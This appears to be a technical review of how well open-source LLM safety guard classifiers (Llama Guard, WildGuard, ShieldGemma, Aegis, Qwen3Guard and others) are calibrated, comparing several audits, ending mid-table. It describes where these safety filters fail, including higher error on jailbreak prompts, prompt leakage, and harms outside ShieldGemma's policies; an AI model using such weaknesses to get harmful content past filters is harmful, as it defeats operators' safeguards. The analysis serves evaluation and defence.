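Liu and colleagues ended their audit by asking developers to publish calibration measurements with every new guard. The makers' reports for Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian don't include any. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026), which compares 14 open guards on 79,331 samples, calls recall the critical metric for safety applications because missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. Its summary of the results covers recall and model size but not calibration. The 4B version of Qwen's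 guard ranks first with a recall of 84.0 percent, while larger models, such as the 12B Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B, miss up to 75 percent of unsafe content.

Recall at a default threshold is a weak basis for choosing a guard. A guard that flagged everything would have 100 percent recall, and a guard can have low recall because its threshold is too high for its scores, as with ShieldGemma 27B on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 4 12B may have a similar problem. On BeaverTails, Lek and colleagues measured its AUPRC at 89.4 percent and its F1 at 69.8 percent, compared with 93.7 and 86.7 percent for Qwen3Guard 4B. The AUPRC gap is much smaller than the F1 gap, so an operator could probably recover part of the F1 difference by lowering Llama Guard 4's threshold.

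Lek and colleagues report both properties by plotting each guard's average rank on AUPRC and F1 against its average rank on Brier score and NLL. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are in the top three on the first pair of measures but rank lower on the second. Operators who plan to use the probabilities would miss this difference on a leaderboard with only F1 or recall.

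## Prompt classification against response classification

An operator who screens both prompts and responses runs the guard twice, usually with the same weights. Inan and colleagues report that the first Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on responses in Meta's own test set, so it ranks both about equally well. But AUPRC only measures ranking, so a threshold that suits prompts may still be wrong for responses.

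### Average error on ordinary test sets

The table gives the average ECE, in percent, of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested on both tasks. The middle column leaves out the two prompt sets that contain only unsafe prompts.

| Guard | Prompts, all seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
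| Aegis-Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |

In the published averages, four of the six guards have a higher ECE on responses than on prompts, while Llama Guard 1 and Aegis-Permissive have a lower one. All four response sets are mixed, so the five mixed prompt sets are the fairer comparison. Compared with those sets, all six guards have a higher ECE on responses, though WildGuard's is only 0.7 points higher.

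This still doesn't show that responses are harder to calibrate, because the two tasks use mostly different conversations. Half of the response average comes from BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, where Alpaca models wrote the answers and at least half of the answers are unsafe.

WildGuardMix is the only ordinary set that has the same 1,725 conversations in both tasks. There, the three Llama Guards have a much lower ECE on responses than on prompts. The table shows why, with error rates calculated from the published false-alarm and miss rates. All figures are percentages.

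| Guard | Prompts: missed | Prompts: error rate | Prompts: ECE | Responses: missed | Responses: error rate | Responses: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 67.3 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 43.6 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.9 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 |

The guards miss about the same share of unsafe items in both tasks. But 44 percent of the prompts are unsafe, compared with only 17 percent of the responses, because chatbots refused many of the harmful requests. Most of the Llama Guards' mistakes are misses, so having fewer unsafe items lowers their error rate. If 44 percent of the responses were unsafe, Llama Guard 3's error rate on them would be 17.5 percent, almost the same as on prompts.

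WildGuard's ECE is also lower on the responses than on the prompts (15.9 against 19.7 percent). The two Aegis guards have a higher ECE on the responses, and Aegis-Defensive's rises from 8.0 to 29.3 percent.

A temperature fitted on prompts may not suit responses. When Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on XSTest, a set of prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on the WildGuardMix responses from 11.1 to 13.0 percent. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered the ECE to 8.6 percent.

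### Jailbreak prompts

On HarmBench's adversarial set, all six guards have a higher ECE on prompts than on responses. The table compares both with ECE on the plain HarmBench prompts, in percent.

| Guard | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
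| Aegis-Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Mean of the six | 37.2 | 50.8 | 20.5 |

Liu and colleagues report an average error of 54.0 percent on jailbreak prompts, but that figure leaves out WildGuard, which has the lowest error. With WildGuard included, the average is 50.8 percent.

They conclude that miscalibration under attack is worse in prompt classification than in response classification, and suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than answers. To check that the guards weren't just failing on long inputs, they split the prompts into three length ranges. The ECE of the three Llama Guards was similar across the ranges, though for Llama Guard 3 it was lowest on the longest prompts (33.4 percent, against 49.6 percent on the shortest).

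The class mix complicates this conclusion too. Presumably all the jailbreak prompts count as unsafe, while about 45 percent of the answers do, judging by the split Liu and colleagues report for a nearly identical set. A guard that labelled everything "safe" with complete certainty would have an ECE of 100 percent on the prompts and 45 percent on the answers. More generally, if a guard missed the same share of unsafe items in both tasks and never flagged a safe one, its ECE on answers would be a little under half its ECE on prompts. The actual ratio is 0.45 for Llama Guard 3, 0.44 for Llama Guard 1 and 0.40 for the mean of the six guards.

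The class mix alone could therefore produce most of the gap. This isn't certain, because the guards raise false alarms on these answers, and the WildGuard figures have the problem described in the previous section.

The rise in calibration error from plain prompts to jailbreak prompts is better evidence that jailbreaks worsen calibration, because both sets probably contain only unsafe prompts. The rise is large for WildGuard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 1 and the two Aegis guards are already poorly calibrated on plain prompts, and jailbreaks change their error little or even reduce it. The two sets come from different parts of HarmBench and contain different requests, so small changes are weak evidence of a jailbreak effect.

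### The 2026 measurements by task

The table averages Lek and colleagues' published ECE values, in percent, over their three mixed prompt sets and over their three response sets.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.6 | 6.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 13.5 | 13.9 |
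| Qwen3Guard 4B | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 29.6 | 8.8 |

Seven of the twelve released guards have a higher ECE on prompts than on responses. The other five, the two Llama Guards and the three sizes of ShieldGemma, have a higher ECE on responses.

For each of the two guards in both audits, a single test set determines whether calibration looks worse on prompts or on responses. Llama Guard 3 looks worse on responses because its ECE on BeaverTails is 26.6 percent. It averages 4.9 percent on the other two response sets, which is lower than its average on prompts. WildGuard looks worse on prompts because its ECE on OpenAI Moderation is 20.6 percent. It averages 5.6 percent on the other two prompt sets, which is lower than its average on responses.

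All thirteen guards, including LLaDA-Guard, have a lower ECE on XSTest's answers than on its prompts. This may be because refusals make unsafe answers rarer than unsafe prompts, as they do on WildGuardMix.

In these results, guards that miss more items than they falsely flag, such as the Llama Guards, tend to have a higher ECE wherever unsafe items are more common, whether the items are prompts or responses. The results don't support the claim that guards in general are better calibrated on one task than on the other. An operator who uses one of these guards with a chatbot that refuses most harmful requests can therefore expect a lower ECE on responses than BeaverTails suggests. *Safety-Flag* can't help test this, because BeaverTails is its only set of prompt-response pairs.

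### Answers from different chatbots

The ECE on responses also varies with the chatbot that wrote them. Liu and colleagues split 540 responses from the adversarial set into ten groups by chatbot. The table shows each guard's lowest, highest and average ECE across the ten groups, in percent.

| Guard | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 10.5 (Llama 2) | 49.4 (Solar) | 31.7 |
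| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8 (Qwen) | 39.4 (Zephyr) | 24.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) | 27.8 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama 2) | 31.4 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 17.4 (Qwen) | 36.3 (Starling) | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) | 20.1 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 3.0 (Qwen) | 30.1 (Solar) | 18.6 |
| MD-Judge | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) | 21.2 |
| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) | 19.8 |

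Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data. Meta trained the Llama Guards on answers from its own Llama models, and NVIDIA trained Aegis on answers from Mistral. The HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard were trained on answers from a wider range of chatbots, which Liu and colleagues think helped them generalise.

The averages fit this explanation, because these three guards have the lowest, but the variation between chatbots doesn't. WildGuard's ECE varies by 28 points across chatbots and the Mistral-based HarmBench classifier's by 27, while Aegis and Llama Guard 3 vary by only about 19. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, but the two Aegis guards do no better than usual on its answers, with ECEs of 30.9 and 25.7 percent.

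The groups are also small, with 33 to 69 answers each. By a calculation like the one for the 200-item sets of *Safety-Flag*, a perfectly calibrated guard would have a measured ECE of about 8 percent on 50 answers. Chance also makes the groups differ. An error rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 5.4 points on 54 answers, the average group size. If ECE varies by roughly as much, the highest and lowest measured values among ten groups with the same true ECE would typically differ by about 17 points.

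By this rough standard, chance could explain the whole spread for MD-Judge, Llama Guard 3 and the two Aegis guards, but not the 39-point spread for Llama Guard 1 or the 34-point spread for Llama Guard 2.

For Llama Guard 1, the share of unsafe answers is probably a better explanation than the training data. Eight of the nine guards have their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers, as we would expect if Llama 2 resisted most of the attacks and so gave few unsafe answers. A guard that misses many unsafe items makes few mistakes when few items are unsafe. Aegis-Defensive, which flags items readily, has its highest ECE on the same answers. Both explanations may be partly right. The class split for each chatbot would help to separate them, but Liu and colleagues don't publish it.

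The published ECE of 27.1 percent for the Llama-based HarmBench classifier on the whole set is also hard to reconcile with its ECEs on the ten groups. Pooling groups can't produce an ECE higher than the average of the groups' ECEs weighted by size, and that average is 19.7 percent for the ten groups. The 62 answers outside them would need an ECE of about 92 percent to make up the difference.

### Prompt leakage

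A guard needs to see the user's prompt when it classifies a response. "Yes, that should work" is harmless after a question about removing a stain and harmful after a question about poisoning a neighbour. But the prompt can also cause prompt leakage, where a different prompt changes the verdict even though the response is the same and equally harmless.

To test for this, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix, replaced every response with a single space, and had the three Llama Guards classify the response. A blank response can't be harmful, so the probability of "safe" should be high in every case. The table gives the average probability of "safe".

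| Guard | After a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the guards behave as if they were still classifying the prompt, but this is only part of the explanation. When Llama Guard 3 classifies prompts, it labels nearly all of the safe ones in WildGuardMix as safe, mostly with high confidence. Yet it gives blank answers to safe prompts an average unsafe probability of 37 percent. A blank answer to a real prompt must itself make the guard more likely to choose "unsafe", perhaps because such conversations didn't occur in its training data. The difference between the two columns is still good evidence of leakage, since the blank answer is the same in both.

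Lek and colleagues ran a more realistic test, pairing each of 250 real, safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe prompt. The table shows how much the average unsafe probability and the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose when the prompt alone changed from safe to unsafe.

| Guard | Rise in unsafe probability | Rise in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.386 | 42.4 points |
| WildGuard | 0.292 | 30.8 points |
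| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 20.8 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.138 | 13.2 points |
| Granite Guardian | 0.122 | 14.0 points |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.099 | 6.0 points |
| NemoGuard | 0.019 | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 0.008 | 0.0 points |

With an unsafe prompt, Llama Guard 3 flagged 52 more of the 250 responses, and Qwen3Guard flagged 106 more. Part of Qwen3Guard's increase may come from strict mode. WildGuard's increase may come from its output format, since it has already written that the request is harmful when it judges the response.

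Some of the measured rise could be legitimate. Lek and colleagues don't explain how they matched responses with prompts, and a response that is safe after one prompt may be unsafe after another, as the stain example shows. The matching can't explain the differences between guards, though, if they all classified the same pairs.

ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate templates for prompts and responses, and Lek and colleagues say that this avoids leakage by construction. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the templates. Llama Guard still leaks, although its instruction also changes between the two tasks. ShieldGemma flags few responses of any kind (the 9B model missed half of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag*), which leaves little room for a rise. NemoGuard may have benefited from its training data. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports that the dataset contained too few refusals,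 because an older Mistral model had complied with many harmful requests. NVIDIA's team added 5,200 synthetic examples in which a chatbot refuses or redirects a harmful request. Such examples teach a guard that a harmful prompt can have a safe answer, but they may not be enough, since WildGuard's training data also includes refusals.

Leakage might also explain why Aegis-Defensive does so much worse on the WildGuardMix responses than on the prompts. Both Aegis guards give a blank prompt exactly the same probability of "safe" as a blank prompt with a blank answer. This suggests they received the same instruction for both tasks and classified the whole conversation. If so, they would probably flag a harmful request followed by a refusal.

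### The same answers after plain and disguised requests

The audit by Liu and colleagues also contains an unplanned test of leakage. HarmBench's ordinary response set (596 answers) and its adversarial set (602) contain almost the same answers, but the ordinary set pairs each answer with the plain harmful request, while the adversarial set pairs it with the disguised prompt that produced it. A guard that judged only the answer would have nearly the same ECE on both sets, because six extra answers can change ECE by only about one percentage point.

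The table shows what happened to the Llama Guards. The first two columns are for the plain requests, and all figures are percentages.

| Guard | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe answers missed | ECE, plain requests | ECE, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 12.9 | 47.0 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.3 | 3.7 | 27.2 | 20.8 |

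A plainly harmful request probably pushes the guard towards "unsafe" more than a disguised one does, so disguising the request should lead to fewer false alarms and more missed harmful answers. This would lower the ECE of Llama Guard 3, whose mistakes are mostly false alarms, and raise that of Llama Guard 1, whose mistakes are mostly misses. The ECE of Llama Guard 2, which makes both kinds of mistake about equally often, should stay about the same. The results match all three predictions, although three guards are too few to rule out coincidence.

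### Confident mistakes on refusals

Leakage matters most when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, because the prompt is harmful but the response is safe. Suppose that a refusal on its own puts the "safe" logit 3 points above the "unsafe" logit, so the guard labels it "safe" with confidence 0.95. If a harmful prompt adds 6 points to the "unsafe" logit, the guard wrongly labels the same refusal "unsafe", also with confidence 0.95.

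The matched-response test suggests that real mistakes are like this. Llama Guard 3's average unsafe probability rose by 0.206, and the share of responses it flagged rose by 0.208. If the guard had only moved borderline cases from 0.45 to 0.55, the average would have risen by about 0.02. The responses that changed verdict must therefore have moved most of the way from 0 to 1, unless the probabilities of the other responses also rose a lot.

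Guards seem to do better on ordinary refusals than on these matched responses. WildGuardMix has 1,440 safe responses but only 971 safe prompts, so at least 469 safe responses must follow harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 flags 3.5 percent of the safe responses, or about 50. Even if all 50 followed harmful prompts, it would flag at most 11 percent of the safe responses to such prompts. The same calculation gives at most 10 percent for Llama Guard 2 and 2 percent for Llama Guard 1.

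Liu and colleagues' results for Claude 2 support the same conclusion. Six of the nine guards had an ECE of 0.0 percent on Claude 2's answers to the jailbreak prompts. Most of these answers were clear refusals, so the six guards must have labelled them correctly with almost complete confidence. Liu and colleagues don't say how many answers there were.

Leakage therefore seems to matter less when the answer is an explicit refusal and more when it is blank, evasive or only partly responsive. This may also be why Llama Guard 3 flags 35.3 percent of the safe answers in HarmBench, where a failed attack doesn't always end in an explicit refusal. Another possible reason is that HarmBench's labels seem to depend on whether the attack succeeded, so some answers labeled safe may still contain something harmful.

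A guard's "unsafe" verdicts on answers can be unreliable even if it wrongly flags only a small share of refusals. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and it refuses 90 of the harmful ones and complies with 10. The guard flags all 10 harmful answers, 9 of the 90 refusals and nothing else, each with confidence 0.95. Only 10 of the 19 flagged answers are harmful, so an "unsafe" verdict is right 53 percent of the time.

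The ECE would be 0.2 percent because, with 15 bins, both confidence levels fall into the top bin, where the 981 correct "safe" verdicts outweigh the mistakes. The ECE for the "unsafe" verdicts alone would be 42 percent.

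## ShieldGemma: one policy at a time and conflicting measurements

Liu and colleagues left Google's ShieldGemma out of their audit, but three later studies measured it and got different results. For the 9B model, they found ECEs of 11.9, 17.8 and 48.4 percent. Different test sets explain only part of the spread, because two of the studies used BeaverTails and got 21.1 and 48.4 percent on it.

### One written policy per call

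Google made ShieldGemma (Zeng et al., 2024) by fine-tuning its Gemma 2 models at three sizes: 2B, 9B and 27B. Each call contains the text to classify, one written policy (such as a ban on hate speech) and a question asking whether the text violates that policy. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Google's *Model Page* words the policies differently for user prompts and chatbot responses.

The team trained ShieldGemma on six kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity) but reports results only for the first four. To get one verdict on a text, they run the model once per policy and take the highest probability.

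Tools differ in how many policies they have ShieldGemma check per call. In the Hugging Face thread *Checking multiple policy rules*, AmenRa asked whether the model could check several rules in a single pass. The reply, worded as if from the model's team, was that Google had trained and evaluated it with one policy per call and recommends using it that way. A later poster reported very poor results with several policies at once. Yet the packaged version from Ollama, a tool for running models locally, returns one Yes or No for all the policies together. Mozilla's documentation page *shield gemma* describes a wrapper that scores each prompt against one policy, which the user chooses in advance, and blocks the prompt if the score reaches 0.5.

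### From two likelihoods to one probability

Zeng and colleagues compute the unsafe probability from the log-likelihoods (LL) of the two possible answers:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{\text{LL(Yes)}/T} + \alpha}{e^{\text{LL(Yes)}/T} + e^{\text{LL(No)}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$T$ is a temperature, as in temperature scaling. The constant $\alpha$ pulls the result towards 0.5, most strongly when both answers are unlikely. For example, if the guard gives a probability of 0.02 to "Yes", 0.001 to "No" and the rest to other words, the unsafe probability is 0.95 without $\alpha$ and 0.73 with $\alpha = 0.01$.

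Google's tests used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, which reduces the formula to the two-token softmax that the other guards use. A copy of Google's model card, *shieldgemma 9b*, shows this version in code, with an example score of 0.731. A score of 0.731 means the "Yes" logit is 1 higher than the "No" logit.

The formula has two settings that could correct calibration, but the paper leaves both off. It makes no claim about calibration and reports no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram.

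### The same text under different calls

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks for help writing a message to an ex-partner that says "I know where you park", and human annotators have labelled the prompt unsafe. The last column shows the gap between the guard's confidence and the correctness of its verdict.

| Call | "Yes" logit minus "No" logit | Unsafe probability | Verdict | Distance |
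|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit content only | −6.0 | 0.002 | safe | 1.00 |
| Hate speech only | −4.0 | 0.02 | safe | 0.98 |
| Dangerous content only | −0.5 | 0.38 | safe | 0.62 |
| Harassment only | 1.0 | 0.73 | unsafe | 0.27 |
| Maximum of the four calls | | 0.73 | unsafe | 0.27 |
| All four policies in one call | −0.8 | 0.31 | safe | 0.69 |

The guard correctly answers that the message isn't hate speech, but a study that gave it only the hate speech policy would count that answer as a confident mistake, because the label covers every kind of harm.

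Taking the maximum score across policies also affects calibration, because each extra policy can raise the maximum but never lower it. Checking more policies therefore means fewer misses and more false alarms. If four policies each flag 1 percent of harmless texts, the maximum flags between 1 and 4 percent.

The maximum can also be too low. If each score is the right probability for its own policy, the probability that the text breaks at least one policy can't be lower than the highest score. In the example, it would be 0.84 if the four violations were independent. Taking the maximum of four perfectly calibrated policy scores can therefore produce an underconfident "unsafe" verdict.

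### What Google's own results leave out

Zeng and colleagues report AUPRC and optimal F1, the F1 at the threshold that maximizes it. Neither metric depends on the default threshold of 0.5. They warn that the guard may be too conservative, meaning that it blocks too much, and advise operators to adjust the threshold. The later studies found the opposite problem at 0.5, with few false alarms and many misses.

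Their test sets don't resemble ordinary traffic either. They started with about 134,000 mostly synthetic examples and kept 15,000, mainly those on which an earlier Gemma model was least certain. They used 10,500 of these for training and 4,500 for testing. A guard trained on borderline cases may give poorly calibrated probabilities on ordinary traffic, where most cases are easy.

Readers can use AUPRC to check whether other researchers ran the guard in a comparable way. The table compares Google's figures with those of Lek and colleagues, in percent.

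| Size | ToxicChat: Google | ToxicChat: Lek et al. | OpenAI Moderation: Google | OpenAI Moderation: Lek et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 77.8 | 59.7 | 88.7 | 61.3 |
| 9B | 78.2 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| 27B | 81.1 | 63.7 | 88.6 | 69.1 |

The 9B results agree to within two points, so the two teams' versions of the test sets can't be very different. The 2B and 27B results are 17 to 27 points apart. Changing the threshold or temperature can't cause this, so the models must have ranked the messages differently in the two evaluations.

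The choice of policies is one possible cause. On ToxicChat, Google took the maximum over all six harms. On OpenAI Moderation, it used that dataset's own definitions as policies and presented each text as a chatbot's answer to an empty prompt. Lek and colleagues used the official chat template, which takes one policy as an argument, but they don't report which policy or policies they passed. It isn't clear why the choice of policies would affect two model sizes and not the third.

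### *Guarding the Meaning*: six guards on BeaverTails

The highest ECE figures for ShieldGemma come from *Guarding the Meaning*, which Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research published in November 2025. Their main goal was to make guards give the same verdict on responses with the same meaning, but they also measured calibration.

A paraphrasing study tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 (1B and 8B), Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B and 8B) and ShieldGemma (2B and 9B). A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rewrote responses based on the ToxiGen dataset and then judged which rewrites kept the meaning. All six guards often changed their verdicts on paraphrased responses. When ShieldGemma 9B gave a response an unsafe probability of 0.75 or more, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 39 percent of cases.

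Some of these reversals may be legitimate, because Qwen sometimes accepts sentences as equivalent when they are not. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were equivalent when Pinneri and Louizos did not also require high confidence.

They then fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of a response about the same score. The shared target score leans towards "unsafe" when a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest. This training needs no human labels.

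The calibration test is separate from the paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos ran every guard on a test split of BeaverTails and compared its confidence with the human labels of the answers. They also fitted a temperature for each guard on a validation set. They don't report the number of bins, the source of the validation set or the policy they gave ShieldGemma. The table shows their results, with all columns except $T$ in percent.

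| Guard | Accuracy | ECE | Fitted $T$ | ECE after scaling | ECE after training | ECE after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 68.4 | 28.7 | 5.00 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.5 | 25.6 | 5.00 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 80.1 | 4.7 | 1.13 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 8.7 | 0.96 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8 | 48.4 | 5.00 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
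| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6 | 48.4 | 5.00 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

The fitted temperatures for Granite Guardian are close to 1. The Llama Guards are overconfident, and the ECE of the 8B model is close to the 26.6 percent that Lek and colleagues measured on BeaverTails. ShieldGemma is much worse calibrated than either family.

The reliability diagrams compare each original guard with a temperature-scaled version and a retrained version. Pinneri and Louizos interpret them as showing overconfidence in the original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models. In their table, scaling alone gives a lower ECE than retraining alone for all six guards, by more than 10 points for ShieldGemma 2B, although they write that retraining matches or beats scaling for the three small guards. Retraining makes both Granite Guardian models worse. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 40%" is higher than the largest reduction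 in the table, 35 percent.

Pinneri and Louizos argue that calibration and consistency improve each other. Part of their evidence is that scaling lowers the rate of verdict changes among ShieldGemma 9B's mid-range scores from 50 to 3 percent. But they acknowledge in the appendix that scaling alters no verdicts, and that the rate falls only because stable items move into the middle range. Consistency training does improve calibration for Llama Guard and, slightly, for ShieldGemma.

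### What ShieldGemma did on BeaverTails

An accuracy below 50 percent could mean that ShieldGemma passed nearly everything or that it flagged nearly everything. The F1 score, 61.6 percent for the 9B model, can tell us which, provided we know which class it was computed for. If it was computed for the unsafe class, as is usual, the guard must have flagged almost nine in ten safe answers. *Safety-Flag* reports a false-alarm rate of only 3.8 percent for the same model, so the F1 score here almost certainly describes the safe class. In that case, the guard correctly flagged only 5.5 percent of all items as unsafe. If 55 percent of the answers are unsafe, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, it caught about one in ten unsafe answers.

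Temperature scaling divided the 9B model's logits by 5.0, which Pinneri and Louizos describe as the maximum, so the fit probably stopped at that limit. The model's ECE was still 38.5 percent after scaling. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was still about 86 percent, so its two logits were at least 9 apart on average before scaling. A gap of 9 corresponds to a confidence of 0.9999.

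A higher temperature limit would have lowered the ECE but not helped an operator. The guard is right on only 47.6 percent of the items, so the best temperature would push every confidence down to its minimum of 0.5. The ECE would fall to 2.4 percent, but the score would no longer distinguish one text from another.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists the published ECE figures in percent. The third row is calculated from Lek and colleagues' results for each set, leaving out PHTest, which contains only safe examples.

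| Study and data | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guarding the Meaning*, BeaverTails | 48.4 | 48.4 | – |
| Lek and colleagues, BeaverTails | 42.4 | 21.1 | 35.5 |
| Lek and colleagues, six mixed sets | 22.0 | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| Lek and colleagues, all seven sets | 19.8 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| *Safety-Flag*, six balanced sets | – | 17.8 | – |

In Lek and colleagues' benchmark, the 9B model has a lower average ECE than every Qwen3Guard model, and its average NLL of 0.40 is the second lowest of the twelve released guards. That NLL is incompatible with the scores in *Guarding the Meaning*. If 52 percent of the verdicts on BeaverTails were wrong with an average logit gap of 9, that set alone would add almost 0.7 to the seven-set average NLL. The two teams must have obtained very different scores from the same weights.

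The two studies also differed on how many unsafe BeaverTails answers the 9B model caught. Lek and colleagues measured an F1 of 68.8 percent, which implies that it caught at least 52 percent, while the figure for Pinneri and Louizos was about 10 percent.

The policy in the prompt is the most likely reason. Pinneri and Louizos built their training data from ToxiGen's statements about groups of people, so a hate-speech policy would have been a natural choice. Given only that policy, the guard should answer "No" to most BeaverTails harms with near certainty. This is a guess, and a mistake in the prompt format could have had a similar effect.

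The results in *Safety-Flag* fall in between. The 9B model missed 50.2 percent of the harmful items, and these misses made up 93 percent of its errors. On these balanced sets, about two thirds of its "safe" verdicts were correct.

### Missing policies or badly placed scores

Confident "safe" verdicts on harmful texts have two possible explanations. The harm may fall outside the policies, as financial crime and privacy violations in BeaverTails do. The guard is then following its prompt, and recalibrating its scores cannot recover the missing information. Alternatively, the guard may give harmful texts higher scores than safe ones but still far below 0.5, which an operator with labelled data could correct.

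*Safety-Flag* favours the first explanation for BeaverTails, where its four-policy version of ShieldGemma missed most harms. That explanation can't fully account for the 50.2 percent average miss rate, because even if the guard had missed every harmful item in BeaverTails, it would still have missed 40 percent on average in the other five sets. Two of those, ToxiGen and ToxiChat, consist largely of hateful or offensive remarks, which the hate-speech and harassment policies should mostly cover.

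AUPRC gives a rough limit on how much missing policies can explain. Suppose a guard ranks some of the unsafe answers perfectly and gives the others the same scores as safe answers, as it might when no policy mentions the harm. If 55 percent of the answers are unsafe, an AUPRC of 86.8 percent means that at most 43 percent of the unsafe answers are in the second group. The table applies this to Lek and colleagues' results on BeaverTails. Its miss rates assume no false alarms, so the true rates are probably a few points lower.

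| Size | AUPRC (%) | Unsafe answers scored like safe ones, at most (%) | Unsafe answers missed (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 86.8 | 43 | 86 | 42.4 |
| 9B | 86.8 | 43 | 48 | 21.1 |
| 27B | 79.1 | 62 | 83 | 35.5 |

For the 2B model, missing policies can explain at most about half of the misses. The rest are unsafe answers that it ranks above safe ones but scores below 0.5. The 9B model ranks the answers equally well and has half the ECE. If both sizes received the same policies, the 21-point gap between them comes from where their scores fall relative to 0.5. However, the 2B model's poor AUPRC on the two prompt sets suggests that something may have gone wrong in that run.

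Missing policies could explain nearly all of the 9B model's misses, but the misses may have other causes. Llama Guard 3 8B, which covers a broader range of harms, has a similar F1 on BeaverTails (67.8 percent) and a higher ECE. BeaverTails' labels may be part of the difficulty, since they can count an answer as unsafe when a guard's policy would allow it.

ShieldGemma 27B is miscalibrated on the harmless prompts in PHTest, and missing policies can't be the cause because these prompts contain no harm to miss. The model flags only 2.0 percent of them, but its ECE is 12.1 percent. False alarms account for at most 2 points of that, and the rest is underconfidence in correct "safe" verdicts. The model is overconfident on BeaverTails, so a single temperature can't correct it on both.

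The cause of the error therefore seems to differ between studies. In *Guarding the Meaning*, nearly all of the 48 percent comes from near-certain "safe" verdicts on harmful answers, probably because the policy in the prompt covered few of them. In Lek and colleagues' benchmark, badly placed scores account for at least half of the 2B model's error on BeaverTails, while the 9B model's error could come mostly from missing policies. No study has measured ShieldGemma's calibration separately for each type of harm, but a small version of that test is possible with *Safety-Flag*'s released verdicts and BeaverTails' category labels.

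## Why the same guard gets different calibration errors in different studies

Only WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 appear in both broad audits. On the four test sets that both teams used in essentially the same form, Liu and colleagues measured a higher ECE than Lek and colleagues in all eight comparisons, often about twice as high. The table gives all figures as percentages.

| Guard | Test set | ECE, Liu et al. | ECE, Lek et al. | Error rate |
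|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 33.8 | 20.6 | at most 23.5 |
| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 19.8 | 8.0 | at most 10.6 |
| WildGuard | XSTest | 5.0 | 3.3 | at most 5.1 |
| WildGuard | BeaverTails | 23.2 | 12.7 | at most 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | 13.9 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
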